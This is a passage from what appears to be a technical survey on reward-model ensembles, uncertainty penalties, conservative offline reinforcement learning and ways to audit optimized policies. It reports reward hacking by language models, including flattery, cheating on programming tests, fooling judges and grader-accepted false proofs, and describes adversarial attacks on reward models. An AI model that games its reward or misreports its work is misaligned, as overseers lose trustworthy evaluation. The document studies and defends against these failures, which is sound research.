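| Robotic hand (3) | 42.2 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes (4) | 43.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

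A penalty rarely helped on average, but it nearly doubled the score on two Hopper datasets, from 54.2 to 105.8 on one of them. The comparison somewhat favors λ = 0, because the other settings had been tuned without a penalty. Those settings had to be tuned in the true environment, and NEUBAY has two that vary by dataset, so dropping the penalty does not remove the need for trials there.

The benchmark scores do not mainly reflect the agent's adaptation after deployment. Without memory of earlier steps, its average score fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL robot tasks and rose slightly on NeoRL. Memory was essential only in the mazes, where the average without it was 1.3.

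Maximizing the average fails the second requirement for a conservative system, that its behavior should have support in the examples, because the agent deliberately tries the unseen arm. It also fails the fourth requirement, protection against catastrophic novel acts. If 99 models predict that an untried action gains 1 point and one predicts that it loses 20, the average is 0.79, so the action looks worth taking. Worst-case optimization over the same models would reject it. The cutoff on disagreement does not help, because it applies only in simulation. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

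### Conservative training before online learning

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative offline training can make a system less safe when it continues to learn after deployment. They trained a language model with 14 billion parameters by DPO at three strengths of the KL penalty. They then optimized each version online against the average score of three reward models, using school mathematics problems. The true reward was the share of correct answers.

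To measure reward hacking, they divided the proxy and true rewards by the size of their starting values and subtracted the second ratio from the first. Cumulative damage is the total of this gap over training, with negative gaps counted as zero:

| β in preference training | Cumulative damage | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
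| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a strong penalty reduces the policy's entropy, meaning that the policy spreads its probability over fewer responses. The policy then concentrates on responses that the reward models disagree about, and optimization exploits the disagreement.

The evidence for this is weak. With three settings and no repeated runs, the damage would increase with β by chance one time in six, which is too often to support the claimed significance level of 0.05. The online penalty also grew with β, so the runs differed in both stages of training, and comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the first stage.

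The damage measure is also hard to interpret, because the gap was negative for most of the training. By Sahoo and colleagues' formula, a negative gap means that accuracy rose more than proxy reward, each relative to its starting value, but they take it to mean that the proxy overestimates true performance. With β = 0.310, the gap fell to about −3 million. The formula adds a tiny constant, probably about 0.0000001, to each starting value to avoid division by zero, so a rise in measured accuracy from 0 to 36 percent would produce a gap of about −3 million. The least conservative version may therefore have improved greatly at some point, and the damage measure would not count this improvement.

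The entropy explanation also has problems. Before online training, all three versions had an entropy between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative one then gained entropy slightly. The theory also appears to contradict the explanation. The ideal DPO policy weights each response's base probability by exp(r/β), so a larger β makes differences in reward matter less. If two responses are equally likely under the base policy and have rewards of 1 and 0, the better one gets 96 percent of the probability at β = 0.310 and 60 percent at β = 2.379. Entropy therefore rises with β, as it does in the derivation in the paper's own appendix.

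It is therefore still unclear whether conservative preference training makes later reward hacking worse. A better test would use the same online penalty for every version, repeat each run, and report accuracy directly.

There is better evidence that the best degree of pessimism depends on the task after deployment. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that give different weights to predicted reward and low uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy got the highest return in online training when the task stayed the same, but the most optimistic one did when gravity, friction, noise and rewards changed. The same reversal appeared in four controlled settings.

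The HiP3 method keeps a pool of policies instead of choosing one penalty in advance. Brief trials on the new task narrow the pool to a shortlist. At each step, HiP3 then picks a policy for the current state, using the rewards observed so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and continues to train that policy. Over 12 datasets, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on unchanged tasks and 77.3 on changed ones. The best of four main comparison methods, which learned online from scratch, averaged 71.9 and 59.4.

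Replacing the shortlisting trials with fitted Q evaluation lowered the average only from 82.1 to 78.4 on four of the datasets with changed tasks. Off-policy evaluation may be adequate here because later experience can correct a poor shortlist. But HiP3 needs 100,000 steps of online training, and its performance drops at the start. Its uncertainty bonus also favors policies that the system has rarely tried in similar states, so even a pool that includes pessimistic policies does not ensure conservative behavior while the system learns.

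## Errors shared by all the models in an ensemble

Tuning the penalty cannot correct an error that every model in an ensemble makes. A shared error produces no disagreement, so a penalty on disagreement leaves it in place and may steer the optimizer toward it. Suppose an ensemble scores three outputs, and the penalty is λ = 2 times the spread of the scores:

| Output | Mean score | Spread | Score after the penalty |
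|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, models disagree | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bad, models agree | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Without a penalty, the optimizer picks the disputed bad output. With the penalty, it picks the other bad output, so true quality does not improve. No other value of λ helps, because the optimizer picks the disputed output when λ is below about 1.1 and the undisputed bad one when λ is higher. It never picks the good output, because that output has the same spread as the undisputed bad one and a lower mean.

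### Shared and separate errors

How much this matters depends on how much of the models' error is shared. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze an ensemble of J judges, which may be reward models or language models that grade responses. Each judge's score is the response's true quality plus an error. In the simplest case, the error of judge j is c + uⱼ, where c is the same for every judge and the parts uⱼ are independent and have equal variance. Then:

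- The error of the mean score has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J.
- The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the judges' scores for one response, is Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

Adding judges shrinks the contribution of u to the mean's error but not that of c, and c has no effect on disagreement. If each judge's error has variance 1 and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, then Var(c) = ρ and Var(u) = 1 − ρ. For five judges:

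| Correlation | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |

The expected disagreement and the variance of the mean's error always add up to 1, so when one falls, the other rises by the same amount. Suppose the penalty is twice the square root of the expected disagreement. As the correlation between the models' errors rises from 0 to 0.6, the penalty falls from 1.79 to 1.13, while the standard deviation of the mean's error rises from 0.45 to 0.82. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the mean overrates a given response by more than the penalty rises from about 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 12. Designers who look only at disagreement would think the ensemble had become more reliable.

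### Scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores can recover the part of the error that all the judges share. Each score is the sum of a response's true quality and the judge's error. If h is any function of the response that averages zero over the candidates, adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged, so the data fit both descriptions equally well.

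If five reward models all give a reply 1.0, the reply may be worth 1.0, or it may be worth 0 and all five may overrate it by 1. Neither a sixth model that gives it 1.0 nor a better formula for combining the scores can distinguish the two cases. Designers need outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

### How search exploits the mean's error

Now suppose the system draws K candidates and returns the one with the highest mean score. Let zₖ be the mean's error on candidate k, and let v be its variance. Assume that these errors average zero and that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For any t > 0,

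E[max zₖ] ≤ (1/t) · log Σ E[exp(t · zₖ)] ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2.

The first inequality holds because the exponential of the largest term is at most the sum of all the exponentials. The second uses the assumption about tails, which limits each expectation to exp(t²v/2). Choosing t = √(2 log K / v) makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives

E[max zₖ] ≤ √(2v log K).

The expected overestimate of the selected response cannot exceed this bound, apart from any constant offset that the judges add to every response to a prompt. Its expected true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the bound. For the five judges above, the bound on the overestimate is:

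| Candidates | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.36 | 2.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.92 | 3.54 |

Searching a hundred times as many candidates raises the upper bound on the average loss of quality by 41 percent, while increasing the correlation between the models' errors from 0 to 0.6 raises it by 84 percent. The bound can be loose. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the average loss never exceeded 12 percent of it.

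The result suits best-of-n sampling better than reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the average and tails of the errors don't depend on what the search has already found. Training a policy against the judges can break this condition by moving the policy toward responses that the judges systematically overrate.

### Measuring the shared part with two anchors

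Designers can estimate shared error with an anchor, a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as an answer key or a held-out reward model. They subtract the anchor's score from each judge's score and treat the difference as that judge's error. But the anchor also has errors, and subtracting its score puts the same error into every difference. If the anchor's errors have variance τ², their effect is indistinguishable from a shared error of variance τ² among the judges.

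A second anchor can remove this distortion. Let e be the true error of the ensemble's mean, and let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of the two anchors, all averaging zero. The measured errors are e − η₁ and e − η₂, and the average of their product is

E[e²] − E[eη₁] − E[eη₂] + E[η₁η₂].

If the three errors are uncorrelated, the last three terms are zero and only the variance of e remains. In a simulation where this variance was 0.625, the estimate was 1.63 with one anchor whose noise had variance 1, and 0.62 with two such anchors.

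The correction fails if the anchors have the same bias as the judges. If the judges and both anchors overrate long answers by the same amount, for example, the bias cancels in both differences and the estimate leaves it out. Two more reward models trained on similar preferences are therefore poor anchors, and an answer key paired with a reward model is a better choice. Where no answer key exists, it is hard to tell whether an anchor is good. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

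Precise estimates also take a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a guaranteed limit on the selected response's error that uses two anchors and does not assume normal tails. They tested it on the mathematics problems with 80 pairs of responses. The estimated variance had a median of 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. The limit was therefore correct but uninformative in all 855 combinations of ensemble, scoring rule and number of candidates. A useful limit would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

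### How much error real models share

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) gave early evidence that disagreement misses much of a reward model's error. They fine-tuned ensembles of reward models from one pretrained language model, varying the starting weights of the final layer and the sample of training data. They then chose the pairs of summaries on which the models disagreed most to label next, but this improved accuracy no more than choosing pairs at random.

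To find out why, they trained a separate model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth, which let them measure each ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13 percent of the variation in error. Yet the predicted probabilities were well calibrated on average. An ensemble's probabilities can therefore match its overall error rate without showing which predictions are wrong. The test also treated any bias in the human labels as truth, so disagreement may be even less correlated with errors about real quality.

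Afrin and Shihab's measurements also suggest that reward models share errors. Averaging four reward models from three families reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would, though this figure may be too low because it relied on a single anchor. Going from one reward model to four improved the ensemble's scores more than its choices. With 32 candidates, it cut the overestimate of the selected response by 33 percent for one generator and 46 percent for another, but reduced the shortfall from the best candidate by only 10 and 16 percent.

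They also compared ways of combining five reward models on 120 mathematics problems with known answers. For 37 percent of the problems, at least one of the 32 candidate answers was correct. Using the plain mean of the rewards selected a correct answer for 12 problems (10.0 percent). Using the minimum or penalizing disagreement selected a correct answer for 13 (10.8 percent) in each case. The generator was very small and only 3 percent of its answers were correct, so the comparison could have missed modest differences.

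Judges from different companies also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above about 2.6.

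All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. A disagreement penalty would be zero for all 29. Some of these items may be ambiguous, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree. But an optimizer would find such cases more often than this test did, because the test involved no search for the models' mistakes.

### Should a system search for high scores at all?

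Some alignment researchers think this problem would remain whatever ensemble is used. A system whose only aim is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly is in effect searching for inputs that the evaluator overrates, because a plan that exploits an error can score higher than every plan that does not. The system does not have to tamper with anything, since the evaluator may be a formula inside its own planning process. Penalizing disagreement among the models does not solve the problem, because the mean score minus the penalty is also an evaluator with errors that the system can exploit.

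For example, one system might try to write correct proofs, while another tries to write whatever a grader will accept as a proof. When both are weak, they behave alike, because a correct proof is the easiest way to satisfy the grader. A much more capable version of the second system would look for false proofs that the grader accepts, but the first system would gain nothing by doing so.

On this view, designers should build systems that pursue the goal itself rather than try to make the grader impossible to fool. Improving the grader along with the system is not expected to help, because judging a plan is no longer easier than producing it once the system knows how the grader works. The argument is about what a trained system aims at, so it is compatible with using a reward model in training. However, training on a flawed reward model can still reinforce behavior that exploits it.

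Critics reply that comparing plans is useful and that nobody has a safe substitute. Developers who give it up may also fall behind those who don't. Defenders answer that a realistic agent considers only a few plans and can avoid lines of thought it expects to be misleading. But people think roughly this way and still fall for scams and cults. If an agent compares only a few plans, its safety depends on how it came up with them.

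The strength of the argument depends on how large the evaluator's worst errors are. If the errors are normally distributed with variance 0.68, the bound on the overestimate is only 6.1 even for a trillion candidates. The argument is much stronger if the search space contains rare inputs with enormous errors. Tests on leading reward models show that a trained attacker can find very bad responses with high scores.

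### Training on disputed outputs

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use such attacks to repair a reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy to write responses that the target reward model scores above the base policy's average but a second reward model scores very low.
2. Keep the responses on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary ones.
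3. Pair each with an ordinary response of above-average score, and label the ordinary one as better.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data and retrain the reward model from scratch.

The attacks worked on three leading reward models. Human annotators agreed that the attacking response was worse in 79 to 100 percent of the pairs, depending on the model. One reward model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

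After two rounds of retraining, the attacks stopped working. Policies trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was protection against overoptimization. The process took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement is informative mainly when it is extreme. Its correlation with true quality was −0.05 on the base policy's responses and −0.70 on the attacks. They conclude that disagreement is better for finding bad examples than for penalizing every response during training, where it may mostly add noise.

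But Adv-RM looks for errors where the two reward models disagree, so it misses responses that both overrate. In the three-output example, it would lower the score of the bad output on which the models disagree and leave the bad output they both overrate in first place. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a case where shared errors seem to matter. Adv-RM reduced flattery of users and cheating on programming tests less than their own method did. They attribute this to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models had learned from the same data. Their method trains an auditor, a network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates whether a response got its score by exploiting the reward model's flaws. The system then lowers the reward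 for responses that the auditor flags as suspicious.

The auditor does not depend on disagreement between ensemble members, because it can use information that the reward model's final score discards. Beigi and colleagues warn that it may still miss failures caused by the preference data. The auditor also stays fixed while the final policy trains, so a policy optimized hard enough might learn to exploit the auditor's errors too.

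### More varied models

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members of their ensembles disagreed too little because they all came from one pretrained model, and they suggested pretraining several. Eisenstein and colleagues later did so and got better ensembles. On summaries and assistant replies, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

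Varying the pretraining does not remove biases that every member of the ensemble learns from the annotators, such as a preference for longer summaries. Kohli's judges differed much more, since different companies had built them, but their errors were still correlated. Designers can also vary the annotators and their instructions, though this would not remove a bias that most people share.

### Outside checks and limits on search

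Outside checks, such as running a program, comparing an answer with a key, or asking an expert, can reveal a shared error because they add information that the models' scores do not contain. These checks need to include outputs on which the models agree. In Kohli's data, reviewing only disputed items would have missed all 29 unanimous mistakes, while checking 32 of the 319 unanimous answers at random would have had about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. The checks also need to include outputs that the optimizer selects, since errors may be rare among other outputs.

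Limiting the search helps even against errors that nobody has identified. Cutting the number of candidates, K, from 10,000 to 100 lowers the bound on the overestimate by only 29 percent. A quantilizer gives stronger protection when bad outputs are rare under the base policy, because its cost bound holds whether or not the models share errors.

Suppose the base policy produces the good output from the opening example 98 percent of the time and each bad output 1 percent of the time. An unrestricted search on the penalized score always returns the undisputed bad output. A 0.1-quantilizer returns a bad output 20 percent of the time when it ranks outputs by mean score, and 10 percent when it ranks them by penalized score. The penalty halves the risk here because the quantilizer can make the undisputed bad output at most ten times as likely as under the base policy.

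## Testing whether a penalized policy is conservative

A penalty can leave shared errors in place, so designers have to test what the optimized policy does. The five steps below together cover the five requirements for a conservative system. The first is to remove the correct reward and see how much of the good behavior depends on it.

### Step 1: train on wrong rewards

This step tests whether the policy keeps to behavior that the dataset supports. Designers keep the dataset and algorithm the same but replace the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. If the penalty keeps the policy to such behavior, it should do so whatever the rewards are.

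Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies trained this way often perform well. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. The table gives D4RL scores for ATAC, which trains its policy against a pessimistic Q-function:

| Data | Logged behavior | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
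| Hopper, mediocre policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, training history | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the mediocre Hopper data, policies trained with any of the wrong rewards did better than the policy trained with the true one. They also kept the robot upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps, compared with 808 steps under the true reward and 457 in the logged data. On a task where a robot arm inserts a peg, ATAC succeeded 82 percent of the time with the true reward and 83 to 92 percent with the wrong ones.

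Li and colleagues made two choices that helped the policies trained with wrong rewards. They removed the recorded steps in which a robot fell, because a policy could otherwise stay within the data by falling. With the true reward, removing these steps raised the score on the mediocre Hopper data only to 88.1. They also chose the strength of the pessimism separately for each dataset and reward by measuring true performance, so the tuning used some information about the true reward.

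Pessimism acts as a constraint. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes whatever reward the dataset contains, subject to staying within the data's support over the long run. In the proof, the algorithm does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under every reward function that matches the recorded rewards, including functions that are very low elsewhere. One of these functions gives a large penalty for each step outside the support, so the learned policy must rarely leave it.

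In the earlier example, γ is 0.99 and an unlogged action has a worst-case value of −100. If every recorded reward is 0, a policy that first takes an unlogged action after 10 steps is worth −90, one that does so after 200 steps is worth −13, and one that never does is worth 0. Even if every recorded reward is −0.5, never taking an unlogged action is worth −50, while taking one after 10 steps is worth −95.

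Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses the same property of pessimistic value iteration to argue that part of a learner's error does not depend on which recorded steps have reward labels.

Imitation lacks this long-term constraint, because a familiar action can still lead somewhere unfamiliar. In Li and colleagues' grid world, an agent must reach a key and avoid lava. Recorded runs stop early if they touch the lava and continue to the end if they reach the key. Imitation follows the most common path into the lava and gets an average return of −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration gets 0.92, the best possible return, with the true reward and all three wrong ones. It gives unseen states a very low value, so it follows the runs that last to the end, all of which reach the key. The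 usual 1/√n margin was unnecessary because the grid world has no randomness.

Such results require favorable data, a property Li and colleagues call positive data bias. Let ε be the largest loss in true return, compared with the optimal policy, among all policies that solve the constrained problem for some wrong reward. The learned policy loses at most ε, plus a term that shrinks with more data and more pessimism. Hopper data is favorable because bad runs end early. HalfCheetah runs all last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate performance. The reward matters more in the Hopper training history because that data contains many ways of staying upright.

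Li and colleagues estimate how favorable a dataset is by dividing the optimal return by the shortfall of the worst policy trained on a wrong reward. With the scores in the table and an optimum of 100, this ratio is about 11.8 for the mediocre Hopper data and 1.7 for the HalfCheetah mixture.

Li and colleagues warn that the bias can also work against the designers' intentions, and then even the right reward would not produce the right behavior. For example, suppose hospital records stop at discharge without marking it as a success. Good treatments then produce short records, and a pessimistic policy may prefer treatments that keep patients in the hospital. They also warn that offline learning can reproduce gender or racial bias in the data, which a different reward would not easily correct.

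A policy that stays within the data is therefore only as safe as the data. Even safe data may not be enough if the policy follows it only approximately. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from the data for 16 simulated safety tasks and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialized method on each task. But on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, its cost was 2.8 to 6.0 times the limit.

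The possible outcomes of this step are:

| Behavior under wrong rewards | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Stays in the data and does well | The constraint works and the data is favorable. A high score is weak evidence that the reward is right. |
| Stays in the data and does badly | The constraint works, but the data includes bad behavior, so good results depend on the reward. |
| Leaves the data | The penalty is too weak or fails to detect unfamiliar behavior. |

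Conservative Q-learning seems to have had the last outcome on data from a mediocre Walker2d policy. It scored 81.4 with the true reward. With the wrong rewards, it scored at most 14.5 and the robot fell after 87 to 322 steps on average, even though the data for those rewards contained no falls.

Policies trained on wrong rewards can score well on D4RL, so *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests learned rewards on new datasets. In one of its button-pressing tasks, policies trained with the true reward succeeded 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for those trained with a standard reward model learned from 500 comparisons.

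With language models, good results under wrong rewards can have other causes. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that training with random rewards raised one model's accuracy on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. One disputed explanation is that the model had seen the test questions during its earlier training. Given 60 percent of each problem's text, it reconstructed the rest for 55 percent of the problems, while a Llama model did so for 4 percent.

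*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) attributes the effect to narrow training prompts, and finds that random rewards on a broad range of prompts make a model worse. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of one model family learned from the same responses and the same random rewards, but their results differed. Designers should therefore try several starting models and use test questions written after those models were trained.

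### Step 2: raise the search pressure

This step tests for overestimation outside the data. Designers optimize harder in stages, for example by doubling the number of candidates, and score the selected outputs with both the proxy and an independent measure of quality. If both use the same scale, the gap for a policy π is

g(π) = average proxy reward − average true reward.

Subtracting the base policy's gap removes any constant offset, which would not affect the choice of output.

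*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* relates this gap to the policies that an optimizer can reach. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, and π₀ is the base policy, then

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M · √(KL/2),

where KL is the divergence of π from π₀. The proof uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. The average error can change by at most M times this distance, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to √(KL/2).

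For best-of-n sampling, the limit is 0.31M with two candidates and 0.84M with ten. With 20 or more, it exceeds M, which is already the most the gap can change, so the bound is useful only when there are a few candidates.

If one method can reach every policy that another can, its largest possible gap is at least as large. But a method that moves the policy further from the base does not necessarily produce a larger gap. Suppose three outputs are equally likely and all worth 0, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1, so the base policy's gap is 0.33. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 gives a KL divergence of 0.280 and reduces the gap to 0.15. Changing them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 gives a divergence of only 0.013 but widens the gap to 0.40.

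A penalty on distance is thus weak against errors in outputs that the base policy already produces often. In the earlier example with five outputs, output *a* is worthless and makes up half of the base policy's outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also considers a proxy that gives output *a* the highest score, 0.90, and scores the others almost correctly. Best-of-n then reduces true reward from 0.31 to 0.18 with two candidates and to 0.05 with four. A policy that always returns output *a* has a KL divergence of only 0.69 from the base policy. Measurements should start at the base policy, since a test that began at n = 100 would miss this decline.

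How easily a policy can reach an exploit also affects experimental results. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted biases in a judge. Once hacking began, the exploiting behavior rose by at least 40 percent over the next 100 steps in almost every run. The exception was a bias toward a strict format, probably because that format was hard for the small policy model to produce. A more capable policy might exploit the same bias quickly, so designers should repeat this test whenever they change the policy model.

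If the gap stays near its starting value, the test finds no added overestimation up to that level of search. If the gap grows while true reward still rises, the scores are too high but optimization is still useful. If true reward falls, the policy is overoptimizing despite the penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports such a fall in a language model trained for clinical counseling. The reward model's score kept rising, but the score on an external benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37.

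The independent measure can also be wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained against judges that reason before scoring also learned to fool the gold judge. Using two independent measures with unrelated errors reduces this risk. Designers should also repeat the test with a more accurate reward model or simulator, because the true-dynamics test showed that some penalties worked only by accident.

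### Step 3: sort the remaining errors by type

Reviewers cannot tell from a smaller gap which errors remain, so they also check whether overestimates have moved from one kind of output to another and whether the outputs still resemble acceptable examples. They take outputs selected with and without the penalty, at the same search pressure, and sort them by type of error without knowing which were selected with the penalty.

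Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show why this is necessary. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to maximize a reward model's score minus a length penalty. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

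They classify the result of correcting one bias by the change in true reward and in other features that should not affect quality, such as expressed confidence or flattery:

| True reward | Other features unchanged | Other features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success, but with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias moved |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias moved, with harm |

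Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test distribution can always distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrected or moved the bias elsewhere, even if the testers know the true reward. The optimized policy may produce outputs that are rare or absent in the test set, and the new errors may occur only in those outputs. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough evidence to establish success. They recommend optimizing from at least two reference policies and measuring several features of the resulting outputs, along with correctness.

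Their theory concerns corrections for a single bias. An uncertainty penalty can also move the optimizer from one error to another, as in the three-output example, so designers should make the same check.

Baldo and colleagues give an example of sorting by type. During training, a second language model looked for behaviors that the reward model seemed to overrate and wrote a specific penalty for each. In clinical counseling, it found 20 such behaviors. Without the penalties, more than 90 percent of the final replies showed at least one of these behaviors, with an average of more than four per reply. With the penalties, the average fell below two and the final benchmark score rose from 3.37 to 3.80.

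A list like this covers only errors that someone has noticed, so reviewers need an "other" category and should read new outputs after every change to the penalty. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the behaviors they had found, but this did not prevent further hacking.

### Step 4: probe familiar-looking inputs with different causes

This step tests whether good results are produced the same way as in the examples. Designers prepare pairs of cases that look alike but have different causes. For the robot with the block, one image shows the block in the slot and the other shows it held in front of the camera. For a programming assistant, one report describes tests that passed and the other describes tests that nobody ran.

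The results have different remedies:

- If both cases get the same score and the same uncertainty, a stronger penalty cannot separate them. The system needs other evidence, such as joint positions or a log of the tests.
- If the false case gets the same score but higher uncertainty, a stronger penalty may help.
- If the false case gets a clearly lower score, the system can recognize this particular difference.

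Designers can also change how a policy's responses are written without changing their content. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one case, rephrasing the responses of a policy trained against a model that scores individual reasoning steps removed 43 percent of its gain in reward, which means much of the gain depended on wording.

Another probe is a canary, a test item used to detect problems with the evaluation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes one whose answer key is deliberately wrong. A system that reasons normally should fail it, so a pass may mean that the system has access to the key. A pass may also result from coincidence or a fault in the evaluator, so designers should investigate before drawing a conclusion.

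Passing these probes gives limited assurance. If a system handles 100 randomly chosen pairs correctly, its failure rate on similar pairs could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Probes written by designers also cover only the deceptive cases they thought of, so the test set should include outputs found by the optimizer.

### Step 5: count how often the system abstains or asks

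This step tests whether the system avoids catastrophic novel actions and remains useful. Designers measure how often it asks for help or uses another safe fallback on a set of ordinary tasks and on a set of unfamiliar situations where no available action is clearly acceptable.

A conservative system should rarely ask for help with the ordinary tasks and usually ask in the unfamiliar situations. If it asks often in both, it may be safe but too disruptive to use. If it rarely asks in either, the fallback does not work. If it asks mostly about the ordinary tasks, its uncertainty estimate is misleading.

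Both rates matter because dangerous situations are rare. Suppose they make up 1 case in 1,000, and the system asks for approval in 90 percent of them and in 5 percent of ordinary cases. Fewer than 2 percent of its questions concern a dangerous situation, so the people who answer may get used to approving everything. The system also acts without asking in 1 dangerous case per 10,000 cases. Designers should include the people in this test and count how many dangerous actions they approve.

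### An illustrative audit

The numbers in this audit are invented. A team uses best-of-256 sampling with an ensemble of reward models, and compares three uncertainty penalties on 1,000 prompts. Reviewers sort the selected outputs:

| Type of output | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty A | Penalty B | Penalty C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 780 | 460 | 850 | 670 | 480 |
| Padding | 10 | 380 | 10 | 200 | 10 |
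| False confidence | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 410 |
| Other mistake | 150 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Request for help | 20 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Average disagreement | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Penalty A removes the exploitation that the team found. Padding returns to its base rate, no other error increases, and the penalized policy gives more good answers than the base policy does.

Penalty B reduces the exploitation. Padding falls by almost half, but it is still 20 times as common as under the base policy.

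Penalty C shifts the exploitation from padding, which falls by 370 cases, to false confidence, which rises by 370. It produces only 20 more good answers than no penalty, a difference within the standard error of about 22. A team that tracked only padding and disagreement could not distinguish C from A, because the two penalties give the same results on those two measures.

Search pressure also matters. With 16 candidates, penalty C gives 830 good answers and 60 cases of false confidence, so an auditor who tested no more than 16 candidates would probably have approved it.

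The team then applies the other steps to penalty A. When they replace the reward scores with random numbers but keep the penalty, 790 answers are good. This is close to the base rate, so most of the gain under penalty A comes from the rewards. In 100 pairs of answers, one citing a genuine source and one an invented source, the system picks the genuine one 88 times, but it still needs a way to look sources up.

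Finally, the team gives the system 200 requests that have no safe answer. It asks for help with only 30 of them and answers the other 170. Best-of-n returns a candidate even when every candidate is bad, so the team requires the system to ask for help when no candidate reaches a minimum penalized score. The team then counts again how often the system asks for help, both on these requests and on ordinary ones.
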